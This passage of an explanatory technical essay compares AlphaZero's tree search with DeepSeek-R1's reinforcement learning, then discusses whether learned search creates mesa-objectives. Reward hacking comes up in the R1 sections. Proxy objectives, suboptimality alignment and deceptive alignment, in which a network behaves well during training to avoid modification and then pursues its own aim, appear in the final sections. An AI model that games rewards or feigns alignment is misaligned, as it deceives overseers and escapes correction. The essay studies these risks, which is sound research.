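4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

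Suppose all 16 responses use the right format and 4 of them are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

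The update then increases

average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where ρ is the response's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes any gain from making a good response much more likely in one go. The last part is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, with a small weight β of 0.001.

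The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning, because they had seen such scorers lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good.

Training took 10,400 updates. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until update 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the limit changed.

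R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the full R1 in more stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it sampled responses from the model, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them, much as STaR does. A final stage of reinforcement learning added neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1's terminal reward therefore comes partly from written rules and partly from a learned estimate of what people prefer.

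### Why R1 has no value network or search tree

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a value network alongside the policy. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives two reasons for leaving out the value network. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which is difficult when the model may later contradict what it has written. A wrong step that the model may soon correct is a weaker sign of failure than a lost queen in chess.

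In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after tuning raised the parameter λ from 0.95 to 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward actually received minus the value network's estimate, so the network's estimates at later steps no longer affect it. This improvement would be expected if the estimates were poor.

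GRPO estimates value only at the start of a response. The mean reward of 16 responses to a question estimates the model's chance of answering it correctly, which is the value of the starting position under the current policy. The program discards this estimate after the update.

DeepSeek also tried to use AlphaZero's approach more directly. It had the model tag its reasoning steps, ran a Monte Carlo tree search over them with a pre-trained value model guiding every step, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. Guo and colleagues report two obstacles. First, there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and limiting the number of continuations at each step could leave the search stuck with mediocre ones. Second, the value model was hard to train well enough for repeated rounds to keep improving the system.

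The DeepSeek-R1 paper also reports problems with rewarding individual reasoning steps. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to decide whether one is correct, and using a neural network to score steps makes reward hacking likely. The step scorer helped to rank finished responses and guide searches, but the paper concludes that these benefits did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

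Guo and colleagues say their failures do not show that these methods can't work. The tree search in rStar-Math, which runs code to check its steps, did improve a small model. Search may be more useful where a program can verify partial work, because it then relies less on the value model.

### The parts side by side

| Part | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes options | Prior over legal moves | Model's probabilities for the next token |
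| What evaluates them in training | Value network and results of games | Grader, after the response ends |
| What evaluates them at run time | Value network and the rules | The model itself, if it checks its work |
| How an evaluation reaches earlier choices | Backup through the tree | One advantage for the whole response in training; rereading the text at run time |
| What decides when to stop | Fixed number of simulations, or a clock | Model's own end marker, or a length limit |
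| What training changes | Policy and value estimate | Policy |
| What remains at run time | Network, search program and rules | Network and a program that samples tokens |

Both systems use a learned policy to propose options. AlphaZero learns its policy entirely from self-play, while R1 learns much of its policy from text that people wrote. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have seen examples of the behavior it seemed to discover. To check this, they used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model released before o1, the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for a version tuned to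 follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without such examples, though this test doesn't show how much they helped R1-Zero.

AlphaZero's backup gives each value only to the moves that led to it, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of the response's length. If the model starts with a mistaken approach, corrects itself and solves the problem, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Over many responses, useful steps should still become more likely, because they appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. Reinforcing the whole response may be one way that a model learns to recover from errors, since training never requires it to avoid them.

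A person sets AlphaZero's search budget, while R1 learns when to stop reasoning. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Sokoban networks learned to gain extra computation by walking in circles, but they lost a little reward for every step. R1-Zero's reward has no such penalty, and only the cap limits the length of its reasoning. This may help explain why R1 sometimes reasons at length about easy questions, which Guo and colleagues call overthinking.

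When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it can still score the game after training, because the rules of chess apply to every game. R1 has no answer key when somebody uses it, because answer keys cover only problems that someone has already solved. It therefore has to evaluate its own partial work.

### A trace that tries, checks and abandons a line

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model to factor x⁴ + 4, and it writes the following (invented) chain of reasoning:

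> Try (x² + 2)(x² + 2). That expands to x⁴ + 4x² + 4, which has an extra 4x², so it doesn't work. I need something to cancel the 4x². Try (x² + ax + 2)(x² − ax + 2). That gives x⁴ + (4 − a²)x² + 4, so a = 2 works. The factors are x² + 2x + 2 and x² − 2x + 2.

The trace contains two proposals, an evaluation of each and a decision to stop. One policy produces all of them by choosing one token after another, whereas AlphaZero uses separate programs and network outputs.

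AlphaZero's search program always uses a new evaluation, but nothing forces a language model to act on its own check. The model could find the extra 4x² and give its first answer anyway, or expand the product wrongly and accept the result. The policy has to learn both to make correct checks and to act on them.

A failed line of reasoning can suggest the next one. The model can see from the extra 4x² what its second attempt has to cancel. AlphaZero's search passes back only a number, with no explanation that could help with a different move.

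R1's abandoned attempts also stay in the text it continues from, whereas AlphaZero returns to the exact position before a move. Keeping an attempt can help R1 avoid repeating the mistake, or mislead it if the attempt contains an undetected error.

### Reward minus a penalty

The standard objective for training a language model by reinforcement learning is to find the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

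where y is a complete response and r(y) is its reward. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes this objective as the basis of PPO and several other methods. For a given question, its exact solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives this by rearranging the objective. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

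β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second part is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

AlphaZero's search approximately solves a similar problem, with the network's prior P in place of the reference model. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* showed that the solution to this problem is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)). The penalty is KL(P, y), with the prior first, whereas in reinforcement learning it is KL(π, π_ref), with the new policy first. The next table applies both formulas to the earlier example, in which moves A, B and C have priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

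| Penalty weight | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlphaZero's search | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | AlphaZero's search | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.035 | AlphaZero's search | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | Reinforcement learning | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With a strong penalty, the two methods give probabilities that agree to two decimal places. As the penalty weakens, the probabilities of poor options fall much faster in reinforcement learning, because they decrease exponentially with the gap in value. AlphaZero's penalty becomes infinite if a move with a positive prior gets zero probability, so every such move keeps some probability. In reinforcement learning, the penalty becomes infinite only when the policy does something the reference model would never do, and it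 is small when the policy stops doing something the reference model did occasionally.

When the reward is 1 or 0, the solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β is 0.2, that factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 before rescaling, and accuracy rises to about 94%. Correct responses keep their relative frequencies, as they do after STaR's filter, so the penalty does not favor a sound argument over a shortcut that reaches the same answer.

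These formulas describe the best possible policy, which training only approaches. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so its objective is slightly different. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the factor would be e¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to make a correct answer certain on almost any solvable problem. R1-Zero still missed about a fifth of AIME problems, so something other than the penalty was limiting it, such as the number of samples or what the network could learn.

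DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, much as each round of AlphaZero's training supplies the next round's prior. If training reached the exact solution every time, n of these 400-update periods would multiply the original model's probabilities by exp(n·r/β), the same as dividing β by n. The run lasted 26 periods. The penalty therefore slows the policy's movement away from its starting point but does not limit how far it can eventually move.

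The two systems also differ in when they solve their problem. AlphaZero solves it again at every position, using values from the current search. R1's training solves it approximately for all questions at once and stores the result in the weights. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between a reward that permanently changes a model and one that guides a single search and is then discarded. If someone changed the scoring rule after training, R1 would need a description of the new rule in its prompt, or more training, because it has no search that applies the rule directly.

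### Searching for formal proofs

Some systems bring back AlphaZero's search. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. Nature Asia (2025) reports that its training data came from automatically translating 80 million mathematical statements into formal language, and that it then learned to find proofs by reinforcement learning.

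At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, a program for geometry problems, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

A proof checker can replace the missing grader because it needs no answer key and works on new problems just as it did in training. AlphaProof can therefore propose a wrong step, but the checker will not accept a broken proof as finished. However, the checker verifies only the formal statement, so if translation changes the meaning of a problem, the result could still be a correct proof of a different problem. The checker also can't rank unfinished proofs by how promising they are, so a search still needs a learned estimate, as in chess.

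AlphaProof's approach suits problems that people can state formally, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits on other kinds of difficult problems. R1's approach works for any question with a checkable answer, but answers are checked only during training.

### Models that learn from written-out searches

Another approach is to record every step of a search program as text and train a language model on that text. Searchformer learned from the steps of the A* search algorithm on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Stream of Search did the same for an arithmetic game, using searches that included dead ends and backtracking.

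Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, propose extending the idea to mathematics under the name Meta Chain-of-Thought, or Meta-CoT. They argue that published solutions leave out most of the work that produced them. A textbook gives a question q, solution steps s₁ … sₙ and an answer a, but the real process was

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where the z's are the unrecorded attempts, failures and ideas. A model that learns only from finished solutions has to produce the first step as if it already knew the rest.

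Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point until it hits another. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. The solution starts by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, for a reason that becomes clear only later. The standard approaches that most contestants tried fail, and published solutions rarely discuss why.

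Xiang and colleagues suggest training a model on written-out searches, including tree searches, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. They also say that the behavior of o1 and an early version of R1 is consistent with having learned to search in text. They base this partly on o1's lead over ordinary models, which tends to grow as problems get harder. Learned search could explain that pattern, but so could making fewer mistakes in long arguments.

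A written-out search gives the network more information than a visit distribution does. If the text includes the value of each option, the model can learn to write a value before it chooses. But the values don't always identify the objective. The two chess evaluators in the earlier example agreed on every training position, so transcripts of their values would have been identical. Transcripts that also gave the reason for each value, such as "a piece ahead" or "likely to win", would have distinguished them.

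DeepSeek did something similar with R1's reasoning, fine-tuning smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without further reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. Written traces can therefore transfer much of what a large model learned by trial and error. The scores do not show whether the smaller model has learned to judge its partial work or mainly to copy good first attempts. Inserting an error into its reasoning and checking whether it recovers would help distinguish the two.

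### Keeping the proposer and the verifier apart

*Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) argues against putting everything into the policy. Its method, ARTS, uses the original language model, unchanged, to generate proposals and trains a separate verifier to choose among them.

Their motivation is that reinforcement learning may suppress correct but unusual solutions. The exact solution of the penalized objective raises all correct responses by the same factor, but real training sees only a few samples. In a simplified model of an update, a response that does not appear in the samples has its probability divided by 1 + α, where

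α = Σ π(y) · [exp(r(y)/β) − 1]

and the sum covers the sampled responses. Suppose the sampled correct responses have a total probability of 0.2 and their reward doubles their weight. Then α is 0.2, and a correct response missing from the sample loses a sixth of its probability. If α stayed at 0.2 for ten updates without the response appearing, it would keep only 16% of its original probability. A response with a probability of 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, so long gaps are normal.

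This model leaves out an opposing effect. When GRPO lowers the probability of the wrong responses in the sample, that probability shifts to other responses, possibly including rare correct ones. The model also assumes that training on one response does not raise the probability of similar ones, which is probably false because the network shares weights between them.

Hong and colleagues tested this prediction. They collected 64 responses to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them for 300 GRPO steps. The two most likely correct responses to each problem became about 1.6 times as probable, while the two least likely correct responses fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. Responses to problems with at most two correct solutions among the 64 fell to about 0.4 times their original probability.

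This is good evidence that training favors common solutions over rare ones. It is weaker evidence for what the paper calls the "extinction" of abilities, because a response that is a third as likely has not disappeared. The paper also tracks the probabilities of exact texts, so a model could become less likely to write one particular text while becoming more likely to use the same argument in other words.

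To train the verifier, ARTS samples complete solutions from the proposer, plus extra continuations from about half of the intermediate steps. A correct solution gets a score of 10 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The verifier learns to give each partial solution a *flow*, which should equal the sum of the flows of its continuations. A step with one correct and one wrong continuation should get 10.1, while a step with two wrong ones should get 0.2. If a search added more wrong continuations to the step with one correct continuation, AlphaZero's mean would fall, but the sum would not. A partial solution can therefore keep a high flow when only one of its many continuations is correct.

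When ARTS generated 16 solutions and used the verifier to choose among them, it scored 74.6% on MATH-500. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.7%. On average, a frozen policy with a good evaluator did about as well as a policy that had learned from the grader, although generating and checking 16 solutions takes more compute per question.

The largest difference was on a subset of hard problems that the trained policy failed in all 16 attempts. ARTS solved 6.9% of them, compared with 2.7% for choosing at random among the original model's solutions and 1.7% for conventional verifiers. Comparing ARTS with the trained policy means little here, because the subset includes only problems that policy failed. The comparison with other verifiers is fairer, but 6.9% is still low. The proposer evidently writes some correct solutions that reinforcement learning makes harder to find, and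 most of the difficulty is in recognizing them.

ARTS also makes the evaluator easier to study, because a researcher can replace the verifier, keep the proposer and see which choices change, as with AlphaZero's value network. R1 uses the same weights to propose and to judge, so changing one may change the other.

### Whether reasoning traces explore systematically

AlphaZero's search program keeps exact records of which moves it has tried and how often, while a reasoning model has only its own text to keep track of what it has tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, examined traces from several leading models of the time and concluded that the models wander through the possible solutions. They found invalid steps, repeated exploration of the same options, and conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning before them.

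They also found that models could appear competent on simple tasks but do much worse on more complex ones. Occasionally missing a case would have this effect. If a problem requires checking 10 cases and a model handles each correctly 95% of the time, it handles all 10 correctly about 60% of the time. With 50 cases, the figure is about 8%. A search program that lists the cases in order would not miss any, however many there were.

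DeepSeek's own results are also evidence that R1's failures within a single chain are partly failures to abandon a bad line of reasoning. Guo and colleagues write that its long chains "sometimes fail to be thorough or become trapped in incorrect logic paths". R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on average in a single attempt, but found a correct answer to 90.0% within 64 attempts. Taking the most common of many answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Starting again should have helped less if each chain had explored its options thoroughly.

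Reasoning models are also weak at checking their own work. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 300 papers, lists unreliable self-verification among the failures that recur across different kinds of reasoning.

But R1's traces are more useful than a set of independent guesses. GPT-4o, a model without this training, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised that only to 13.4%. The two models differ in more than their use of search, so the gap does not measure how much backtracking contributes. A more direct test would use puzzles with a short, known list of options, count the options each trace skips or repeats, and compare those counts with whether the model finds the answer. Newer models' traces may be more orderly than those of 2025, since training methods and the length of reasoning have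 changed.

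## Whether compressing search into a policy creates a mesa-objective

When DeepSeek-R1 drops one approach to a problem and tries another, no search program makes the comparison. If the model ranks its options by some standard, it learned to do so in training. The same goes for a chess network that chooses moves without a search. One argument concludes that training networks on hard tasks will tend to give them mesa-objectives, and that these may not match the base objective. It has four premises:

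1. Hard, varied tasks reward a system for searching at run time.
2. Training therefore tends to find networks that search.
3. A search needs a criterion for ranking its options.
4. Training tests only a network's outputs, so the criterion may be a proxy for the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons for all four that apply to training in general, although they call their work speculative. Distillation adds another reason to expect learned search, because a small search inside the network may be a good way to predict the result of a large one outside it.

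### When a search is worth building

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so 10 bits pick out one option in about a thousand and 20 bits one in about a million. Training can use its bits to tune the network's stored responses or to build a search inside the network, which then adds more bits each time the network runs.

Their model of this choice has N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a search that supplies x bits in every situation, and it divides the rest equally among the N kinds of situation. Each situation then gets

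(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = 50x, so each bit of search costs 50 bits of training.

| Kinds of situation, N | Total with no search (x = 0) | Total with the most search possible (x = 20) | Best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | Any |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
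| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, those 50 bits could instead give each kind 5 bits of tuning, so training builds no search. With 100 kinds, they could give each kind only half a bit, so training puts all 1000 bits into search and x reaches 1000/50 = 20.

The best choice jumps from no search to only search because every bit of search takes the same amount of training. If x bits took 2.5x² instead, 20 bits would still take 1,000, but the early bits would take less, and the best x would be N/5, up to the limit of 20. With 50 kinds of situation, training would build 10 bits of search and have enough left for 15 bits of tuning, a total of 25 bits compared with 20 from either method alone. So the model can also predict a mixture of search and heuristics.

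Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful assumption is that different situations have nothing in common. A network that has learned to recognize a knight fork can use that knowledge in thousands of positions, which makes N much smaller than the number of positions. The model also treats a bit of search as equal to a bit of tuning, which holds only where the search's criterion agrees with the base objective.

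### Chess, Go and short descriptions

Developers in 2019 usually spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected training to do most of the optimization and leave behind a network of well-tuned heuristics. They thought this approach had already reached its limits in chess, shogi and Go, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search. They thought a plain Q-learning network, which rates every move in one pass, would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally to play chess well.

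The look-ahead in Leela's network supports part of this prediction. But nobody has shown that the network ranks lines of play by a criterion, and the 2019 prediction doesn't specify how well a network has to play before it needs a search.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. Chess has a huge number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. A network that contains this strategy could have a much shorter description than one that stores a response to each position. Similarly, a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training that strongly favored short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if it used only that maze.

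### A planner inside a planner

AlphaZero already has a search program, so its network might gain little from learning to search as well. Hubinger and colleagues agree, and suggest using hand-written search to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

Their formula doesn't show this by itself. If a search program adds 15 bits to every situation, the total rises by 15 for every x, and the best x stays the same. The program changes the best x only if extra bits eventually stop being useful. Suppose a task with 100 kinds of situation needs 20 bits and gains nothing from more. Stored responses supply at most 10, so a network without the program has to search. With a program that supplies 15, stored responses can provide the remaining 5.

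This reasoning is weaker for a distilled policy, because AlphaZero's training loss compares the policy's output with the result of 800 simulations, and the network produces that output in a single pass without help from the search program. A network that could do some of the search internally would predict the result better and have a lower loss, even if its look-ahead didn't make the full program play better. That may be why Leela's network learned to look ahead although its developers built it for use with a search.

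The objection is stronger if the network supplies only an evaluation and the program chooses every action. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the base objective and combining it with a powerful hand-written optimizer. Training then penalizes a wrong prediction even when it would have led to a good action, and programmers know which output contains the objective. But the prediction can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's was for ring-shaped groups. Predicting the result of a game between two strong searchers may also require some look-ahead.

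The Sokoban network and R1 have no search program, so by the same reasoning, learning to search would help them more.

### The cost of searching

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay by Ivan Vendrov, disputes the inference that training will find search because search would help. Short programs are often slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, has a very short description but needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort 10 items. People like short programs because they are easy to write. Gradient descent instead tunes the weights to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 steps in sequence and 100 kilobytes of memory. A search has to generate, store and evaluate its candidates within that budget, using resources that could have gone to better heuristics.

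Hubinger and colleagues agree that limits on run time favor stored heuristics. In their model, such a limit caps x, the number of bits the network gets from search. With 100 kinds of situation and a cap of 5, the network gets 5 bits from search and 7.5 from tuning, or 12.5 in total, which is only slightly better than the 10 it gets without search. They even conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

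Memory has the opposite effect, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a computation over several passes. If each pass allows 5 bits of search, four linked passes raise the cap to 20, and the best total returns to 20. The Sokoban network does this by carrying its plans from one step to the next, and a language model can do it by rereading its own text.

A single forward pass may also be able to carry out some optimization. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* points out that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their prompt, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally. One commenter on that essay doubts that anyone knows which architectures can support a direct optimizer.

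John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that efficient search looks at few candidates. A person planning a trip thinks about subproblems and constraints instead of listing every possible plan. Wentworth therefore defines search as a procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Vendrov uses the word only for procedures that evaluate many candidates, so by his definition a person who considers a few dozen is hardly searching. But he accepted that general-purpose heuristics are a further argument for learned search, and added this to his essay.

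The definitions differ less on whether there is an objective. A procedure of Wentworth's kind takes the objective as an input, so somebody could in principle replace the objective, even if the procedure examines only one candidate. Finding heuristics that need little compute in a network is therefore evidence against slow, exhaustive search, but not necessarily against a mesa-objective in this looser sense.

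Vendrov also makes an exception for domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is close to such a domain, and the network trained on it did learn to plan. Its design lets it plan with little computation, because it can extend routes on every square of the board at once. By contrast, Vendrov thinks that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, very likely plays well without evaluating many possibilities.

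Even a search that the network has enough compute to run must develop through small changes to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues note that training may never find a good algorithm if half of it is useless on its own. This is probably less of an obstacle in chess than in some other tasks, because looking one reply ahead already helps, and looking two ahead helps more.

### What a cache can contain

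Branwen describes AlphaZero's network as a cache, which suggests an objection to the premise about criteria. A cache stores answers without the reasons for them. If the network only stores the results of the search, then only the search program has an aim.

A literal lookup table has no mesa-objective, since, as Hubinger and colleagues say, a model that learns the output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. But a chess network is also given positions that were not in its training data, so it has to compute an answer. That computation might rank possible outcomes, or it might only combine patterns from similar positions, and we can't tell which from the description of the network as a cache.

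A network without a criterion can still repeat the mistakes of a search that had one. Vendrov expects AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search, but suggests it may generalize badly in similar ways because it learned to imitate a search. If KataGo's search wrongly treats a ring-shaped group as safe, a policy trained on that search will probably leave the group undefended too. Judging by its moves, the policy would seem to share the search's false estimate, although it may not contain one.

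Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a criterion either. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes two programs, the Imagination-Based Planner and Thinker, that learn which imagined futures to examine, then pass the information to a policy instead of using it to improve a candidate plan. People would still have to look inside the policy to find out whether it ranks anything. The related Dreamer programs use a learned world model to train a policy but don't plan with it at run time.

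So it is true that a search needs a criterion, but only because the 2019 definition of search includes one.

### How a proxy could survive training

Hubinger and colleagues express the last premise as two optimizations, one inside the other:

θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The network with weights θ selects the policy π_θ that scores best on its mesa-objective, O_mesa. Training then selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy, so training can't select between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy.

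They illustrate this with a lamp that comes on ten seconds after someone presses a button. The base objective rewards light. A network whose objective is to press the button and a network whose objective is to have the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the training data contain enough information to tell the two objectives apart. But training doesn't use that information to choose between the networks, because their outputs are identical.

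Some proxies may even have an advantage over a distant goal, because they spare the network from working out at run time what leads to that goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Limits on run time therefore make learned search less likely, but they also make any search the network does learn more likely to use a proxy.

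One reply is that varied training data can eliminate proxies, as self-play in chess eliminates piece count as a proxy for winning. Hubinger and colleagues consider deliberately training on situations where each proxy fails, but they warn that this gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. For example, an objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter alternatives.

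The proxies that are hard to eliminate are those that fail only in situations that training almost never produces, such as the large rings in Go. The number of proxies may not be the main difficulty, because if each new situation eliminated half of those remaining, 20 situations would be enough to eliminate a million.

A distilled policy can depart from the reward in two ways. The search may use a value estimate that differs from the reward, and the policy may learn a criterion that differs from the search's. Because the policy is trained to match the search, a policy that copied the search's criterion perfectly would also copy any error in the value estimate.

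### A search that does not decide the output

Even a network that searches and has a criterion might not use that criterion to choose its action. In the puzzles that Leela "forgets", earlier layers seem to find a solution by looking ahead, but a late layer replaces it. A criterion used in those earlier layers would not explain the move that Leela plays.

Training should weaken such an override only where it makes the training loss worse, and Leela's override seems to help in ordinary positions. The Sokoban network's plans have more control over its moves. So we need to ask how much of a network's behavior its search determines, and in which situations. The 2019 definition of a mesa-objective leaves open how much the search must contribute to the output.

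### Three outcomes of amortization

Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate proxies. Suppose that a hand-written planner controls the robot by comparing routes and choosing the one that leaves the floor cleanest. A network learns to reproduce the planner's choices in homes where all the dust is on the floor, and then controls the robot without the planner. There are three possible results:

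- *Stored answers*: the network has learned which way to go in rooms like the ones it saw. It does not rank routes, so it has no mesa-objective.
- *Faithful search*: the network compares routes by how clean they leave the floor. Its criterion can be slightly wrong, because the network has to represent it approximately in its weights.
- *Proxy search*: the network compares routes by how much dust ends up in the vacuum cleaner. In the training homes, the best way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot behaves as the planner intended.

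These networks could make the same choices in every training home. They would differ in other conditions.

| What changes | Stored answers | Faithful search | Proxy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot enters a home with an unusual layout and a potted plant | Makes mistakes that serve no common aim | Finds a new route that cleans the floor | Finds a new route to the plant and vacuums up the soil |
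| The network gets more time per decision | Changes little | Cleans the floor better | Collects more dust, even if the floor is no cleaner |
| Researchers edit the criterion inside the network | Has no separate criterion to edit | Plans routes that satisfy the new criterion | Plans routes that satisfy the new criterion |

Testing the networks in a different home is the best way to tell faithful search from proxy search. A change in the owner's preferences, such as wanting less noise, would not distinguish them, because all three networks would behave as before unless the new preference were part of their input.

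Extra search time can make a harmless proxy harmful. Suppose one route in 100 leads to the plant and collects more dust than any ordinary route. A proxy search that compares 10 random routes will find a route to the plant about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 63% with 100 routes and 99% with 500. A tight limit on computation can therefore hide the proxy during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *suboptimality alignment*, where a system behaves well only because of a limitation, such as not having found the more complicated strategy.

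*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that a network that only stores answers will use extra computation during training to fit its training data more closely. If those data contain little unsafe behavior, more training should make the network safer. A planner with more computation, however, can depart further and further from its earlier behavior. One commenter objects that developers may use extra computation to generate more data, which could include the unwanted solutions that a planner would have found. Another points out that the prediction leaves out the possibility that the network learns to plan.

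The editing test can mislead, because one edit can change many choices without changing a criterion. Steering Leela, for example, may only have weakened a habit. Edits are better evidence of search if the network then produces new multi-step plans that make sense only under the new criterion. If an edit made the robot prefer dust in the attic, a network that searches should make the robot open the attic door first.

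Behavioral tests could also fail if the network recognizes them. Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a network pursues the base objective during training only to avoid modification, then pursues its own objective afterward. This requires an objective that extends beyond the current episode, a model of the training process and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Deceptive alignment seems very unlikely in the game-playing systems, because a network that sees only chess boards or Sokoban levels gets no information about its training. It is harder to rule out in language models, because their training data includes text about machine learning.

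### Where a reasoning model might keep its criterion

A reasoning model could also store answers, search using the training objective or search using a proxy for it. But its search criterion could be in the prompt or in the text it writes, as well as in its weights.

If somebody asks a model for the cheapest way to send a parcel, the prompt contains the criterion. If they change "cheapest" to "fastest", a model that uses the prompt's criterion should choose a different service and give different reasons for rejecting the others. The chess and Sokoban networks have no such input, so training had to build any criterion into their weights.

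The weights still determine what the model does with the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a network that has absorbed the base objective into its own from one that gets information about the base objective from its input. The second network may optimize for the objective described in its input, or use that description to predict what others want while optimizing for something else. A model that switches from the cheapest service to the fastest could be doing either.

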